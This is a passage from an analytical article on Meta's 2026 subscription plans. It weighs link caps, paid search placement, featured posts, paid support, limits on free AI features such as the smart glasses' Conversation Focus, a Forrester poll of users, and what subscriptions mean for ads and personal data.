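| Chance to be featured in Facebook's Feed | Ordinary posts, among the ads | No | Yes, if featured posts replace ordinary ones |
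| Chats with a human agent | Mostly help pages and forms | No | Only if free help gets worse |

Instagram has long kept web addresses in captions from working as links, which is why so many posts end with "link in bio". A link takes people out of the app, and Meta can't show them ads once they leave. Meta now sells an exception to this restriction, but it limits how many links subscribers can add each month. According to Meta's list of benefits, the monthly caps for links in Instagram reels are the same as those for links in posts. To double both, an Advanced subscriber has to upgrade to Expert, which starts at $149 according to BIZNEWS365. An extra link costs Meta almost nothing to display, so the caps mainly keep people in the app and give subscribers a reason to upgrade.

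Facebook users, by contrast, had been able to post links freely. In a limited test in December 2025, Meta allowed some Pages and professional profiles only two posts with links a month unless they paid for Meta Verified. Weeks later, Meta said that the core apps would stay free, so it evidently doesn't count unlimited links as core for professional accounts.

Automatic follow invitations, another benefit of Advanced, are a less clear case. Social Media Today notes that Facebook had already let people automatically invite those who interact with their posts. If free users keep that tool, the benefit adds little for subscribers, but if Meta removes it, free users lose a feature they had.

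Meta Verified already offered better placement in search. This probably matters little when someone types a full name, since few profiles will match, but it matters more for a search such as "wedding photographer", where many profiles match and people rarely scroll far. The person searching may also lose out if a paying photographer appears above a more suitable one.

Meta promises Advanced subscribers only an "opportunity" to be featured on Facebook, though BGR wrote that their posts would appear at the top of other people's feeds. The effect on other users depends on what a featured post replaces. If it replaces an ad, they lose nothing. If featured posts replace five of the 100 ordinary posts someone sees in a day, everyone else has 5% fewer places to compete for. Meta's list doesn't specify what featured posts replace or whether they carry a label, as ads do.

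Support is different because people need it most when they're locked out of their accounts and can't use even the free core functions. They may not be able to buy help at that point, because Meta requires a subscriber's account to be active and in good standing. Paid support therefore works like insurance, which people have to buy before anything goes wrong. Selling it also weakens Meta's incentive to improve free account recovery, although the fees could pay for more agents.

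### Limits on free AI use

Meta's promise is vaguest about AI, because the company hasn't said how much use counts as "basic" or published the free daily limit. If Meta cut that limit from 30 images to ten (invented figures), it could still say that basic use was free. Outsiders can't readily check whether free users get less now than they did before Meta One.

In July, Meta announced that it would soon charge for certain advanced AI features, according to Social Media Today. The clearest example that summer was Conversation Focus, the voice-amplifying feature of Meta's glasses. Early testers in the United States and Canada had used it for free since December 2025. At the end of June, Meta said in its *AI glasses release notes* (2026) that Premium subscribers would get "expanded access". The change limited everyone else to three hours a month of a feature they already had.

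Sood (2026), in *Meta now wants you to pay for this smart glasses feature*, reported that the feature runs entirely on the glasses, so computing costs can't explain the limit. Sood thought the limit set a precedent for charging for other such features. Tom's Guide's *Meta’s rate limiting its most important smart feature* called the limit a new low for "tech shrinkflation" and stressed how much the feature matters to people who are hard of hearing. TechRadar's complaint was titled *How can we now trust Meta won’t paywall any AI glasses feature?*

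Within weeks, Meta paused both the free and the Premium limits, as Subscription Insider's *Meta Pauses Subscription Limits for Smart Glasses Feature After Pushback* (2026) reported on 27 July. Early testers would keep free access while Meta worked on what its spokesperson Tyler Yee called "a better approach". But Meta said in a statement quoted by 9to5Mac that the pause was only "for now", and Android Authority noted that Meta had left its options open.

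Meta still planned to sell some premium features for the glasses, arguing that charging heavy users helps keep hardware prices down. That argument is fair to someone deciding whether to buy the glasses, who can take the limit into account, but it is much weaker for people who had already bought them.

None of this broke the promise about the apps, since the glasses are a separate product and the feature was still in early testing. But it is good evidence against the most generous reading of that promise, because Meta was willing to charge for something people already had for free. It also suggests that public complaints can protect free users when a loss is easy to see, though a gradual fall in search results is much harder to notice.

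### How people reacted

After the May announcement, The American Bazaar (2026) quoted several anonymous Instagram comments. One person predicted that Meta would charge for simple functions now and for the apps themselves next. Another expected the extra analytics to be "super useful". Nickolas Diaz of Android Central also looked through the comments and found opinion split, with some creators in favour.

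Such comments show what some people feared, but not how many people feared it. People who are angry about an announcement are more likely to comment on it than people who don't care, and reporters then quote only a few of the comments. An angry comment also doesn't show that the person who wrote it will use Instagram less.

Forrester had run a more systematic poll on 27 and 28 January, before Meta announced any prices. It surveyed 455 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who used at least one of the three apps every week. About 15% said they would probably or definitely subscribe, and 70% said they probably or definitely wouldn't. Asked to choose up to three valuable features from a list of eight, 47% chose none. Audience and privacy controls were the most popular, at 27%, while 19% chose anonymous Story viewing.

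Many who wouldn't pay saw no value in the extras after years of using the apps for free. Some found paying for social media exploitative, and others refused on principle to give Meta money, often because of privacy concerns or a dislike of AI. These answers suggest that the free apps already satisfy most people, which fits Meta's claim that the plans are optional.

Forrester drew the poll's sample from its own online research community and didn't weight it to match any country's population. Only about 68 people said they were likely to subscribe, so the 39% of them who would pay no more than $3.99 a month amount to roughly 27 people.

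Reuters and BIZNEWS365 quoted no users or critics in their reports on the September launch. The 15 million subscriptions and trials by then are better evidence of the response. Even allowing for the phased rollout, they fall far short of the 15% of users who said in Forrester's poll that they would pay, but in any poll some people who say they will pay don't.

### Whether Meta will rely less on ads and personal data

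Like Malay Mail, Digital Watch's *Meta turns to subscriptions amid growing AI infrastructure costs* presented the plans as a way for Meta to rely less on advertising. Some users may hope that Meta will also have less need to track them if it has paying customers.

The Plus plans give little reason for that hope. Subscribers still see ads, so Meta still gains from knowing what they might buy. Only a separate subscription, available in the EU and Britain, removes the ads. Instagram Plus may even give Meta more information. A subscriber who sorts followers into family, colleagues and climbing friends tells Meta more precisely what those relationships are than it could easily infer, though Meta hasn't said that it uses the lists for advertising.

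A large subscription income could make Meta more willing to accept stricter privacy rules, because it would have other income if ads became less profitable. Meta is far from having that much subscription income, since advertising brings in about 98% of its revenue. Such a shift would also have a drawback for people who don't pay, because the more Meta earned from subscribers instead of ads, the less it would lose by making the free apps worse.
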